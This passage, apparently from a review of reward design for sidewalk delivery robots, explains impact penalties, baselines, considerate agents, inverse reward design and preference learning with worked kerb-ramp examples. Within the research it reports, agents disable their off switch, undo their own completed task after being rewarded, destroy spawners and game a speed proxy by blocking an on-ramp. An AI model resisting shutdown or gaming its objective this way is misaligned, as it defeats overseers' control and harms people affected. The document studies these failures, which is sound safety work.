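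A planner with explicit constraints can also do well. *Hierarchical Learning-Enhanced MPC for Safe Crowd Navigation with Heterogeneous Constraints* (2025) combines a learned component with a planner that repeatedly computes a short path within set limits. The robot reached its goal in 99.4% of runs and collided in 0.5%, leaving about one run in 1,000 for all other outcomes, so constraints need not make a robot freeze in the conditions tested. It also disturbed pedestrians less than the methods it was compared with. The two papers used different tests, so the higher success rate here doesn't show that constraints work better than penalties.

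How researchers measure freezing also affects these results. Malmir and colleagues describe timeouts as the standard proxy for freezing. By that measure, a robot that stops for ten seconds in the middle of a crossing but still arrives on time would count as a success. Zhang and colleagues measure the share of time a robot spends almost stationary. That would include the ten seconds, but it would also count a polite pause against the robot.

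Stopping is often the right choice. A robot that can't find a safe path can wait for the crowd to thin, and a late meal does little harm. But it should not wait on a curb ramp or in a bike lane, so designers have to limit where it may stop as well as when it may move.

Designers can also limit the harm from contact instead of forbidding it. At 0.2 m/s the 50 kg robot has one joule of kinetic energy, compared with 56 at 1.5 m/s. A rule that allowed this speed among people would let the robot creep out of a crowd that would otherwise trap it. But the robot could still unbalance someone who walks with a stick, and the whole trip would take 33 minutes at that speed. The rule would therefore suit the last few metres of a crowded crossing better than a busy street.

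## Can a robot be penalised for side effects nobody listed?

Penalties and constraints for specific harms cover only what designers have thought of. An impact penalty is meant to cover the rest by taking points from the robot for any large change to the world that its task doesn't require. Designers would then not have to list vases, flower beds and people's ankles one by one.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, give the common form. At each step the robot receives

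reward − β × d(current state, baseline state)

A state is a full description of the robot and its surroundings. The penalty measures change from a baseline state, d is how far the current state deviates from that baseline, and β is the penalty's weight.

A strict ban on irreversible changes would stop a robot from breaking a vase on its way across a room, but it would also stop it from breaking eggs for an omelette. With a suitable weight, a penalty for such changes would deter the robot from walking into the vase to save a second or two, but still let it make the omelette, because the reward for that is larger than the penalty for breaking the eggs. The designer doesn't have to mention vases or eggs, but does have to choose a baseline, a measure of deviation from it and a weight for the penalty.

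### Three ways to measure a change

A simple measure is whether the robot can still get back to the baseline, but under this measure the robot loses the same number of points for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred. Krakovna and colleagues show this with a simulated robot whose way is blocked by a box. The robot can push the box into a corner, where it stays for good, or take a slightly longer path and push it aside. The robot can push the box back from there, but then ends up on the wrong side of it. Since neither choice lets the robot restore the exact starting state, it loses the same number of points for both. The robot took the short path and left the box in the corner.

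Their alternative, relative reachability, measures how much access the robot has lost to all possible states. In a world without chance, the reachability of state y from state x is

R(x, y) = γⁿ

where n is the number of steps the robot would need to bring about y, and γ is a number slightly below 1. Reachability is 1 for the state the robot is already in and 0 for one it can never reach. The deviation is then

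d = the average over all states y of max(R(baseline, y) − R(current, y), 0)

A robot that pushes the box into the corner can no longer reach any state in which the box is somewhere else, so it receives a larger penalty than if it had pushed the box aside.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with a set of auxiliary reward functions, which are other goals the robot might have had. Their method is called attainable utility preservation. If Qᵢ(s, a) is the most the robot could earn under goal i after taking action a in situation s, then

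penalty = λ × Σ|Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, nothing)| ÷ ΣQᵢ(s, nothing)

where λ is the weight and "nothing" is the action of doing nothing. The auxiliary goals can be random. A robot that breaks factory equipment becomes worse at a great many goals, probably including the one its designers meant to write down. The formula counts gains in ability as well as losses, because a robot that disabled its own off switch would gain ability and become harder to correct.

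Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, give the robot a bonus instead of a penalty. Somebody may want it to do another task in the same place afterwards, and a robot that has broken the vase can't put flowers in it. If future task i would take Nᵢ steps from the current state, the bonus is proportional to

the average over tasks i of γ^Nᵢ

The robot receives the bonus in full when the current task ends and in small fractions before that. On its own, this bonus would reward the robot for taking food away from a person about to eat it, since some future task might need the food. Krakovna and colleagues therefore compare the robot with an imaginary one that has done nothing, and replace Nᵢ with the larger of the two robots' step counts. A task that would have become impossible anyway then earns no bonus. In a world without chance, this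 version creates the same incentives as relative reachability.

### The robot on the kerb ramp

Suppose the sidewalk robot has to wait at a crossing. It can save 20 seconds, worth 20 points, by blocking the kerb ramp instead of waiting beside it. A wheelchair user who needs the ramp then has to stay in the road for 30 seconds until the robot leaves.

To keep the arithmetic short, four later states stand in for all the possible ones. The baseline is the robot waiting beside the ramp, two seconds away, and γ is 0.99 per second.

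| Later state | Time from beside the ramp | Time from on the ramp | Reachability from beside | Reachability from on the ramp | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robot across the road | 12 s | 10 s | 0.886 | 0.904 | +0.018 |
| Robot back at the café | 20 s | 22 s | 0.818 | 0.802 | −0.016 |
| Robot at the depot | 60 s | 62 s | 0.547 | 0.536 | −0.011 |
| Wheelchair user on the sidewalk | 5 s | 7 s | 0.951 | 0.932 | −0.019 |

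Relative reachability counts only the losses:

(0.016 + 0.011 + 0.019) ÷ 4 ≈ 0.0115

For attainable utility preservation, suppose each auxiliary goal pays one point for bringing about one of the four states. The gain then counts too:

(0.018 + 0.016 + 0.011 + 0.019) ÷ (0.886 + 0.818 + 0.547 + 0.951) ≈ 0.020

With a penalty weight of 1, the robot gains 20 points by parking on the ramp and loses at most a fiftieth of a point. To keep it off the ramp, the weight would have to exceed about 1,700 under relative reachability or 1,000 under attainable utility preservation. But at a weight of 1,000, the robot would also lose about 14 points for driving two seconds along an empty sidewalk, because that takes it two seconds nearer to or further from the first three states.

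The penalty is so small because both methods measure what the robot could still do. It could drive off the ramp in two seconds and let the wheelchair user up, so the state in which she has got up the ramp stays almost as reachable as before. Neither method counts the 30 seconds she spends in the road. If γ were 1, so that only permanent losses counted, the relative reachability penalty would be zero. These measures are much better suited to permanent damage, such as a broken vase, than to temporary obstruction, such as a blocked ramp.

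### Compared with what?

If the baseline is the starting state, the world as it was when someone switched the robot on, the robot can be penalised for changes that people make. In one 2018 test, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi towards a hungry customer. Once the customer eats it, the robot can no longer reach any state that contains the sushi. With the starting state as the baseline, robots using relative reachability or attainable utility took the dish off the belt, which Krakovna and colleagues call interference.

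Designers can instead compare the world with what it would have been if the robot had done nothing since the start. The customer eats the sushi in that world too, so the robot has no reason to touch it. But this baseline led to a different fault, called offsetting. In one case, a robot earned a reward for taking a vase off a belt before it fell off the end. The vase would have broken if the robot had done nothing, so the robot collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

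Turner and colleagues' method compares each action with doing nothing for that one step. The robot loses points for each change only once, when it happens, so it gains nothing by undoing the change later. Some effects are delayed, such as a vase breaking some time after it is dropped from a tall building, so the software has to simulate what would follow if the robot did nothing more. With this baseline, relative reachability avoided the bad behaviour in the sushi, vase and box tests. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) also uses the one-step baseline, and penalises only changes for the worse.

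Sometimes a robot ought to undo what it has done. Krakovna and colleagues describe a robot that opens the front door to go to a shop. If it leaves the door open, the wind will knock over a vase inside. Under the one-step baseline, the robot loses points for the vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't win them back. Once the door is open, a broken vase is the default outcome, so the robot leaves the door open.

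The kerb ramp has the same problem. The robot loses its fraction of a point when it drives onto the ramp. From then on, doing nothing means staying there, so the robot loses no more points by staying. It would lose a little more by backing off to let the wheelchair user through.

| Baseline | Fault it invites | Invented sidewalk example |
|---|---|---|
| The starting state | Preventing changes that people make themselves | Getting in the way of a café owner who is taking in the chairs |
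| Doing nothing from the start | Undoing the task's own good effects | Delivering a parcel, collecting the reward and taking the parcel away again |
| Doing nothing for one step | Leaving harmful effects in place | Staying on the ramp |

Krakovna and colleagues prefer the second baseline in the table. To prevent bad offsetting, they suggest rewarding the robot for every state in which its task remains done, such as every second the parcel is on the doorstep. Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans (2021), in *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects*, raise three objections. A reward large enough to stop the robot from undoing its task may also be large enough to outweigh later harms. Some tasks have no clear finish. A robot that keeps earning points after finishing has a reason to avoid being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is unsolved and that designers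 need a new baseline.

Doing nothing can also be dangerous. Lindner and colleagues point out that a car on a highway will probably crash if its software stops acting. Measuring side effects against that crash would also hide smaller harms. In an example from the 2018 paper, a car on a winding road gets no penalty for spilling coffee over its seats, because it would have been wrecked if it had done nothing. A sidewalk robot can usually stop safely, but not when it is halfway across a road.

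### Tests in small worlds

Turner and colleagues ran five tests in gridworlds, simulations in which a robot moves from square to square. They compared a robot using attainable utility preservation with one using relative reachability and one with no impact penalty.

| What the robot should not do | Attainable utility | Relative reachability | No penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push a crate into a corner | Passed | Passed | Failed |
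| Bump into a person walking back and forth | Passed | Passed | Failed |
| Disable its off switch | Passed | Failed | Failed |
| Put a rescued vase back on the belt | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stop a pallet on its way to a person | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Turner and colleagues don't take this as proof that attainable utility is the better measure. The relative reachability robot compared the world with how it would have been if the robot had done nothing from the start, and it counted only losses. They expect it would pass all five tests if it used their baseline and counted gains too. The attainable utility robot also had a perfect model of its world and planned nine steps ahead. A version that learned without a model failed the off-switch test.

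The auxiliary goals were random, and five were enough in the crate test. This supports the idea behind the method, since a robot that stays able to achieve a few arbitrary goals seems to stay able to achieve many others.

The future-tasks tests included the sushi belt, a vase, a box, and puzzles in which the robot had to collect coins without pushing boxes into places where they would get stuck. The table shows the average number of unwanted changes per run. The last two rows use a neural network to estimate the bonus because an exact calculation ran out of memory on the largest puzzle.

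| Added to the robot's reward | Took the sushi | Broke the vase | Trapped the box | Trapped boxes, 2-coin puzzle | Trapped boxes, 3-coin puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Bonus for being able to return to the start | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Future-tasks bonus, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |
| Future-tasks bonus, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 | 1.04 |

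The baseline almost eliminated interference with the sushi and made no difference in the other tests, where nothing happened unless the robot caused it. Where the exact calculation was feasible, the version with a baseline caused no unwanted changes. The unwanted changes that remain in the last row therefore come from the network's errors, which a real robot would also make.

The usefulness of these results depends partly on how researchers chose the weight. In the 2018 tests, they tried eight weights and kept the one that did best on a hidden score, which included the side effects the robot was supposed to avoid without being told, but nobody has such a score for a street. For the future-tasks bonus, researchers kept the largest weight that still let the robot do its task, which a designer could do without knowing the side effects in advance.

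### SafeLife

In *SafeLife 1.0*, Wainwright and Eckersley (2019) built a harder test out of the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid of living and dead cells. A living cell survives if two or three of its eight neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Small disturbances can spread a long way. The robot earns points for building or removing certain patterns. Green patterns scattered among them don't affect its reward but collapse easily. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from how they would have been without the robot.

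In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) used attainable utility preservation to train a robot in the game SafeLife. A neural network generated the single auxiliary goal from pictures of the game, without any information about green cells. They compared this robot with one trained the same way but without the penalty.

| Task | Side effects compared with no penalty | Reward compared with no penalty |
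|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, few green cells | 28% | Higher |
| Build patterns, more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Build patterns while other cells grow at random | 39% | 111% |
| Remove patterns | About 75% | About the same |

The penalty reduced side effects in every task, and the robot also earned more reward in two of the four. Turner and colleagues suspect that the penalty happened to guide learning in a useful direction. However, they tested the robots on the same levels they had used for training, and side effects tended to increase with the number of different levels. To their surprise, four or eight auxiliary goals worked less well than one. The robot became more cautious when the penalty had five times its usual weight, and it stopped moving at even larger weights.

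### A street where people keep moving

In some SafeLife levels, cells called spawners keep producing new life at random. Wainwright and Eckersley trained robots there with a penalty for every cell that differed from its starting state. The robots lost so many points to random changes that they learned little about their task, and destroying a spawner became a way to avoid further losses. Turner and colleagues found that a starting-state penalty prevented more side effects than attainable utility in two of the levels without random growth, but with random growth the robot usually earned no reward.

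A street is more like the levels with spawners, because people arrive, leave, open umbrellas and move their bicycles. If the penalty were measured against the street's starting state, the robot would lose points for all of these changes.

Comparing the street with what would have happened without the robot avoids this, but the robot then has to predict what people would have done. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a person who walks into a room and, one time in ten, knocks over a vase. The robot should not interfere that one time, and should not break the vase itself the other nine. An average over all ten doesn't distinguish these cases, so the robot would need to know which one it was in. A simulator can replay the same random events with the robot standing still, but Krakovna and colleagues don't see how to do this outside a simulation.

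Small actions also have large consequences when people react to one another. Suppose a pedestrian steps aside for the robot, reaches the crossing a second later and misses the light. A minute later, she and the people who had to walk round her are 80 metres from where they would have been. A robot penalised for changes in exact positions would lose points for all of this. Lindner and colleagues argue that in such surroundings a robot with a large penalty weight does nothing, while one with a small weight can cause harm, because the penalty doesn't distinguish harm from ordinary disturbance. A robot that predicts consequences more accurately has a stronger incentive to do nothing, since it foresees more of them.

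A less detailed description of the street would help, such as one that records how many people are on the block but not where each one is standing. However, that description would be the same whether the wheelchair user was on the sidewalk or stuck in the road. Lindner and colleagues prefer comparing probabilities, an idea from earlier work. If a pedestrian has about an even chance of catching the light with or without the robot, the robot has had little impact on her, even though it changed what happened that day. In 2021 they knew of no method that put this into practice.

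### When the robot injures someone

Attainable utility preservation measures the robot's own abilities. If the robot knocks a man down and drives on, it can reach the café, the depot and the far side of the road as quickly as before. The method therefore doesn't penalise the robot for injuring him unless one of its auxiliary goals depends on him.

Even a goal that does depend on the person may count for little. Suppose the robot injures the wheelchair user so badly that she can't get to the sidewalk at all. In the kerb-ramp table, the last state falls from 0.951 to 0, and if nothing else changes the penalty is

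0.951 ÷ 3.202 ≈ 0.30

With a weight of 1, the robot loses as many points as it would for a third of a second's delay. It would lose far fewer if it had a thousand auxiliary goals and only one involved her.

In gridworld tests, a robot with attainable utility preservation learned not to bump into a walking person, although nobody had told it that people matter. Its random goals assigned a value to each complete arrangement of the grid, including where the person was, so removing the person changed many of these values at once. This was practical because the grids had only dozens of possible states. Designers of a sidewalk robot would have to choose a small set of goals, and if those goals were related to deliveries, the robot could again injure people without penalty.

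Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, criticise earlier methods for counting only the robot's own future abilities. They propose counting what others can still achieve. In the simplest version, the robot finishes its task before anyone else acts, and it maximises

α₁ × its own reward + α₂ × the expected value to others of the state it leaves behind

The robot works from a list of goals that people might have, with a probability for each, so it doesn't need to know who will come next. The weights α₁ and α₂, which the researchers call caring coefficients, determine how much the robot gives up for others.

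Designers can also replace the expected value with the value to whoever is worst off, or count only losses compared with the start. In one simulation, a robot had to leave a doll for others to play with. It put the doll near most of them when it used the expected value, and where nobody was too far from it when it used the value to whoever was worst off. When only losses counted, it left the doll where it was, because moving it would have made things worse for one of the others.

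In another test, two simulated robots each had to build a box in a workshop with only one key. Each robot lost one point per step, and the second lost 100 points if it couldn't finish.

| α₂ (α₁ is 1) | What the first robot did | First robot's score | Second robot's score | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below about 0.011 | Left with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| About 0.011 to 1 | Returned the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
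| Above 1 | Let the second robot go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

The first robot lost one point by returning the key but saved the second robot 90, so even a very small coefficient changed the first robot's behaviour.

The same method gives a sensible answer at the kerb ramp. If the wheelchair user loses a point for each of her 30 seconds in the road, the robot parks on the ramp only when

20 > α₂ × 30

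which means when α₂ is below about 0.67. A robot that counted her time as equal to its own would wait beside the ramp. But if she had to wait only ten seconds, the same robot would park, although ten seconds in traffic may be much worse for her than 20 seconds' delay is for someone's dinner. The designer could set her loss at ten points per second, and the robot would then stay off the ramp in both cases. Somebody would still have had to decide how much her safety counts, as with the penalties for listed harms.

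Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues acknowledge several limits. People on a street act while the robot is still carrying out its task. One version of the method allows for this, but it assumes that everyone else follows a fixed policy. In the simplest version, a robot may avoid finishing its task if it would then lose points for its effects on others. The researchers leave open how to get a realistic list of people's goals, and different people's points may not be comparable.

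One of their examples shows how one person's strong feelings can affect everyone else. A robot's shortest path runs through a garden whose owner gets very upset when anyone walks there. With a coefficient of 1 for the owner, the robot goes round the garden. With a coefficient of 10, it loses 50 points to build a fence, and a third party also has to take the long way round.

The result also depends on whose interests the designers include. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) analyses an assistant that tries to increase its user's empowerment, roughly the user's ability to influence what happens next. A bystander loses out when the assistant often takes actions that increase the user's empowerment and reduce the bystander's. A typical case is a bottleneck that the assistant controls. A robot on a kerb ramp controls such a bottleneck, and if it counted only its customer's interests,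 it would have no reason to move.

### When change is not harm

An impact penalty measures how much the robot changes its surroundings, but people care more about whether the change is bad. Lindner and colleagues give the example of a chemical plant whose software earns points for production and loses them for each kilogram of waste. It would choose a reaction that produces a little toxic waste over one that produces a lot of oxygen. Adjusting the penalty doesn't help, because the plant shuts down if the penalty is high and may release poison if it is lower. Similarly, a sidewalk robot penalised for each object it moves would lose more points for driving through a heap of leaves than for pushing a blind man's cane out of his reach.

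The same penalty would discourage useful changes that nobody asked for, such as the plant's software capturing carbon dioxide for free, a hypothetical example from Lindner and colleagues. Designers can choose auxiliary goals that distinguish good changes from bad ones, but they would then have to specify what people value, which the penalty was supposed to make unnecessary.

The weight on a side-effect penalty is hard to set even when the measure of side effects is good. Turner and colleagues suggest starting high and lowering the weight until the robot does its task. Lindner and colleagues warn that the range of useful weights may be very narrow, so a designer who lowers the weight in steps could go straight from a robot that does nothing to one that does harm.

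There may be no useful weight. To keep the robot off the kerb ramp, λ had to be about 1,000, and at that weight the penalty for ordinary driving was about seven points a second. A 267-second trip would then lose about 1,900 points in penalties and 267 for time. If the delivery earns 2,000 points, as in an earlier example, the robot scores better by staying at the depot, and any weight low enough to make it leave would also let it park on the ramp.

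In *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, Overman and Bayati (2026) adjust the weight automatically so that the rate of harm settles at a chosen target. Their approach resembles the Lagrangian method, but the adjustment happens during use instead of training. Someone still has to recognise each harm when it happens, and the company's data may not show a wheelchair user waiting in the road.

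### Learning side effects from complaints

Saisubramanian, Zilberstein and Kamar (2020), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects due to Incomplete Knowledge of AI Systems*, describe a method that doesn't treat every change as suspect. The robot first works out how well it could do its task. It then learns from people's feedback which of its effects they dislike, and looks for the policy that will

minimise disliked side effects, provided that task score ≥ best possible score − slack

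The slack is the most task performance the designer will give up. Suppose the best possible trip takes 267 seconds and includes parking on the ramp, and waiting beside the ramp instead adds 20 seconds. A slack of 10% gives the robot 27 extra seconds, which is enough to wait beside the ramp. A slack of 5% gives it only 13, so it parks on the ramp however many people complain. A route with two such ramps would need 40 seconds of slack.

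A company would find it easier to set a slack than a weight of 1,000, because it can calculate in advance how late its deliveries might be. But this method puts the task first, unlike the rulebooks for self-driving cars, which can put safety first. Putting the task first seems acceptable when the side effects are minor nuisances, but to prevent injuries the robot would need a separate constraint that no amount of delay could override.

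Somebody also has to suffer or notice a side effect before the robot can learn to avoid it. Saisubramanian and Zilberstein (2021), in *Mitigating Negative Side Effects via Environment Shaping*, add that feedback is often expensive, and that how fast a robot learns depends on how its software represents the world. If the software doesn't distinguish ramps from the rest of the kerb, the robot won't learn from a complaint about one ramp to keep off the next. *Adaptive Querying for Reward Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) combines several kinds of feedback to try to learn more from each request, and reports fewer side effects in four simulated settings.

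Saisubramanian and Zilberstein propose that people also make small changes to the robot's surroundings that reduce side effects without preventing the robot from doing its task. They asked volunteers whether they would be willing to make such changes, and in experiments the approach reduced side effects. At the crossing, a city could mark a waiting place beside the ramp that would let a robot set off just as quickly. Parking on the ramp would then save no time, so even a robot told only to be fast would have no reason to do it.

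## Can the robot learn what people want instead?

Even with penalties, constraints or impact measures, a robot treats the objective somebody wrote as complete and optimises it. A robot can instead infer what people want from evidence such as the written objective itself, recordings of people driving, or people's choices between possible paths.

### The written objective as evidence

A designer usually writes a reward function with certain situations in mind and adjusts it until the robot behaves well in them. Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) argue in *Inverse Reward Design* that the resulting function is good evidence of what the designer wants in those situations, but not in others.

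Their method assumes that designers tend to write reward functions that work well, by their own standards, in the setting where they test the robot. If w* is the objective the designer intends and w is the one they write, then

P(w, given w*) is proportional to exp(β × V)

Here V is how good the robot's behaviour in the test setting would be under w* if it optimised w. The number β measures how skilled the designer is, and at zero they write at random. The robot works backwards using Bayes' rule:

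P(w*, given w) is proportional to P(w, given w*) × P(w*)

where P(w*) is how likely each intention was before the designer wrote anything.

Suppose a designer tunes the speed-only robot on empty paths, using an objective that subtracts one point per second. The designer may also have wanted it to lose 0, 10 or 100 points each time it passes close to a person. All three penalties lead to the same driving on an empty path, so the written objective is not evidence for one over another. The robot keeps its initial probabilities for the three penalties, say 80%, 15% and 5%.

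The robot then meets a crowd. Driving through it takes 20 seconds and involves three close passes, while going around it takes 50 seconds and involves none.

| Intended loss for a close pass | Probability | Score for driving through | Score for going round |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 80% | −20 | −50 |
| 10 points | 15% | −50 | −50 |
| 100 points | 5% | −320 | −50 |
| Average | | −39.5 | −50 |
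| Worst case | | −320 | −50 |

A robot that maximised the average score would drive through. It would act exactly like a robot with a single, averaged objective, so its uncertainty would make no difference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore have the robot draw a sample of likely intentions and choose the path with the best worst-case score. This robot goes round, although nobody told it that close passes matter.

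The result depends on where the designer tested the robot. Suppose the tests took place in this crowd, and the designer could have written either the speed-only objective or one that made the robot go around it. With β at 0.01, a designer who wanted to deduct 100 points per close pass would write the speed-only objective about 6% of the time. A designer who didn't mind close passes would write it about 57% of the time. The robot would treat the speed-only objective as strong evidence that close passes don't matter. That would be a mistake if the designer had looked only at travel times during the tests.

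### Lava on the test map

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the method in a gridworld. The designer wanted the robot to reach a target quickly and keep off the grass, and wrote an objective for a map of 70% dirt and 30% grass. The test map also had lava on 5% of its squares, which the objective didn't mention. The researchers counted the runs in which the robot entered lava.

A robot that took the objective literally often drove through lava. A robot using inverse reward design reliably avoided lava when its sensors identified each type of terrain. In another test, one sensor registered lava as the target and the other registered it as grass. The robot went to a target that both sensors identified.

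The researchers then removed the lava label and gave the robot 50 raw measurements for each square. The method worked nearly as well when they fitted the designer's objective directly to these measurements. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as dirt, grass or target, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target. A sidewalk robot could have the same problem if its software had to label everything it detected as clear or blocked.

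Planning for the worst case also makes a robot avoid unfamiliar things that are good. The researchers give the example of a giant pot of gold. Similarly, a sidewalk robot might avoid a newly painted robot lane. The researchers suggest the robot could ask its designer about such cases, but it may stop until someone answers. In *Confused by baby goats, having car nightmares, struggling to move from LA*, Lichtenberg (2025) reports that a Serve Robotics delivery robot in Los Angeles froze in front of a pet baby goat, which its training data hadn't covered. In a dense crowd, every route may be unfamiliar, so this caution could make the freezing problem worse.

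### Learning from driving and from choices

Many researchers who train robots by imitation use SCAND, a set of recordings of people remotely driving wheeled and legged robots around a university campus in Austin, Texas. However, each recording shows only the path the driver took, not how much better or worse other paths would have been.

For *HALO*, Seneviratne, An and colleagues (2025) asked annotators to look at images from the robot's camera and answer five yes-or-no questions: whether the robot could turn left, turn right, slow down or speed up, and whether it was in danger or driving badly. The researchers used the answers to rank possible movements, then trained a reward function to reproduce the rankings. They labelled about 107,000 frames from the SCAND dataset and added about 33,000 of their own, mostly from short drives that would have ended badly if they had continued.

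They used the same algorithm to train some robots with this reward and others with a hand-written one, which covered distance to the goal, distance to obstacles and smooth movement. They then ran each robot ten times in three real places.

| Share of runs that reached the goal | Crosswalk with pedestrians | Pavement in low light | Hallway with glass walls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned reward | 80% | 90% | 80% |
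| Hand-written reward | 50% | 10% | 0% |
| Conventional planner with a laser sensor | 80% | 100% | 0% |

The learned reward did much better than the hand-written one, but it clearly beat the conventional planner only in the hallway, where the laser sensor failed to detect the glass. The results also depended heavily on the training algorithm. With a different one, robots trained on the learned reward reached the goal in only 10%, 70% and 10% of runs.

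The same group later asked people to compare whole paths (Seneviratne, An and colleagues, 2026, *CHOP*). For each of 187,920 SCAND images, they drew four paths: the one the robot had taken, versions of it turned to the left and right, and one leading to a point an annotator had clicked. Annotators could also tell the robot to stop. Comparing every pair of paths gave 1,127,520 choices.

To turn choices into a reward, the researchers used the Bradley–Terry model. If two paths have rewards r₁ and r₂, the chance that someone prefers the first is

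1 ÷ (1 + exp(r₂ − r₁))

If 88 out of 100 people prefer a wide pass to a close one, the wide pass has a reward about two points higher.

They retrained three existing navigation policies in two ways. One version imitated the path that won the most comparisons for each image, and the other used a reward learned from all the comparisons. They tested these and the original policies on a four-legged robot among pedestrians, with no separate safety system to prevent collisions. Each version made 45 runs.

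| Training | Reached the goal | Collisions or human interventions per run |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded driving | 20% | 0.96 |
| Preferred paths | 49% | 0.53 |
| Reward learned from all comparisons | 56% | 0.21 |

People's choices clearly added information that the recordings lacked, but the benefit was uneven. One policy, ViNT, had more collisions and interventions in two of the three test places after it learned to imitate the preferred paths. Even the best version reached its goal in little more than half its runs, so none of these robots was ready for a sidewalk without a separate safety system.

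### Preferences that nobody expressed

Collecting choices takes a lot of work, so some researchers automate it. In *SPLC*, Chen, Fu and colleagues (2026) wrote rules to decide which of two short stretches of driving is better. They trained robots with three standard algorithms and tested each in 500 simulated trips among six pedestrians. The table shows how often the robots collided.

| Source of the reward | IQL | CQL | TD3BC |
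|---|---|---|---|
| Written by hand | 6.2% | 63.6% | 13.0% |
| People's comparisons | 6.8% | 17.4% | 7.0% |
| Comparisons made by rules | 5.4% | 4.6% | 7.4% |

The rules did best with two of the three algorithms. With the third, the reward learned from people's comparisons led to slightly fewer collisions, but the robot trained with it ran out of time in 30.8% of trips.

The rules prefer a stretch without a collision to one with a collision. If both or neither have a collision, the rules prefer the one that makes more progress towards the goal. Closeness to people affects only the strength of the preference. Even if the faster stretch passes dangerously close to someone throughout and the slower one never does, the strength falls only from 0.70 to about 0.62, where 0.5 means no preference. This ranking is another hand-written objective, and it favours speed over personal space whenever nobody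 gets hit.

Vision-language models can also evaluate a robot's behaviour. *From Obstacles to Etiquette* (Fang, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which a conventional planner finds three to six collision-free paths and draws them on the camera image. A vision-language model then picks the path that would least disturb people, for example by not driving between a photographer and the people posing. The researchers used GPT-4o, a large model, to choose paths for 4,851 images, and trained a smaller, faster model to make similar choices. In four real-world situations, the robot never entered the areas where people were interacting and spent less time in people's personal space than robots using other methods.

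This division of labour is sensible because avoiding collisions doesn't depend on the model's judgement. *Vision-Language Models for Deployable Social Robot Navigation* (2026), a survey, sorts such systems into five groups by how the model's reasoning reaches the robot's controls.

It is less clear how well the models understand people. *SocialNav-SUB* (Munje, Tang and colleagues, 2025) used 60 crowded scenes from SCAND. At least five people per scene answered questions such as whether a pedestrian was giving way to the robot. The best vision-language model tested agreed with people less often than a simple set of rules did. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may well do better. But people often disagreed with one another, so some of the questions have no single right answer.

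Gaze is particularly ambiguous. Someone staring at a robot may be inviting it closer or may just be curious. In *Using Vision-Language Models as Proxies for Social Intelligence in Human-Robot Interaction* (2025), an expert accepted a model's description of people's behaviour in 14 of 17 cases that depended on distance, but in only 65 of 108 that depended on where people looked.

Even a model that can infer what people want may not act on it. In the talk *Implications of Human Model Misspecification for Alignment*, Dragan (2024), who helped develop inverse reward design, recalls worrying that a robot told to clean a room would destroy a house of cards. By 2024 a language model could infer that the owner would want to keep it. But nobody had a reliable way to turn such inferences into an objective, and a model could reverse its answer to a moral question when someone reworded the question.

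### Staying close to acceptable driving

Designers can also keep an imperfect objective, or proxy, and limit how far it can change the robot's behaviour. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) start from a base policy that people already find acceptable, such as ordinary human driving. The proxy correlates with what people want in the situations this policy usually produces, but may not elsewhere.

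They measure the difference between the two policies by how often each situation and action occurs:

χ² = the sum of (new share)² ÷ (base share), minus 1

Suppose a robot under human control (the base policy) spends 1% of its time within half a metre of someone. If a new policy raises this to 10%, χ² is about 0.8, and at 50% it is about 24. The new policy is not allowed to do anything the base policy never does, because χ² would then be infinite.

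Laidlaw and colleagues prove that

true gain ≥ (proxy gain − √((1 − r²) × χ²)) ÷ r

where r is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward under the base policy. The gains are measured in standard deviations of each reward under that policy. With r at 0.8, the robot in the example needs a proxy gain of more than 0.54 to guarantee an improvement if it spends 10% of its time close to people, and more than 2.95 if it spends half its time there. Training therefore maximises the proxy minus a penalty for the square root of χ².

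They tested this on the traffic simulation in which Pan and colleagues' policy had raised average speed by blocking the on-ramp. The base policy followed a standard model of human driving. The true reward is the negative of total commute time, so numbers closer to zero are better.

| Policy | True reward, in thousands |
|---|---|
| Base policy | −2.28 |
| Trained on average speed alone | −57.38 |
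| Trained on average speed, kept close to the base policy | −1.15 |
| Trained on the true reward | −0.93 |

Without the penalty, the result was about 25 times worse than ordinary driving. With it, the policy still optimised average speed but achieved more than four fifths of the improvement possible from training on the true reward. However, the researchers tried several penalty weights and reported the result that scored best on the true reward, which a designer wouldn't have. The theory suggests a weight, but a designer has to estimate r to calculate it.

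It matters that the penalty compares situations as well as actions, because a robot that steers only slightly further left than a human driver at each moment may still end up in the bike lane. In an insulin-dosing simulation, comparing only actions gave no improvement over the base policy, while comparing both improved the true reward by about a third.

In *RANGER*, Pang, Xia and colleagues (2026) used a related penalty for a robot among pedestrians. They first trained it to imitate 94 km of simulated driving, only a tenth of which came from people. Then they trained it further, rewarding it for avoiding collisions, giving way, joining a flow of pedestrians and going round groups, and penalising it for departing from the policy it had learned by imitation. They tested both versions 200 times in each of three simulated buildings.

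| Building | Trips with a pedestrian collision, imitation only | After further training |
|---|---|---|
| Warehouse, few people | 11.0% | 7.0% |
| Hospital, more people | 30.5% | 17.0% |
| Office, dense crowd | 33.5% | 20.0% |

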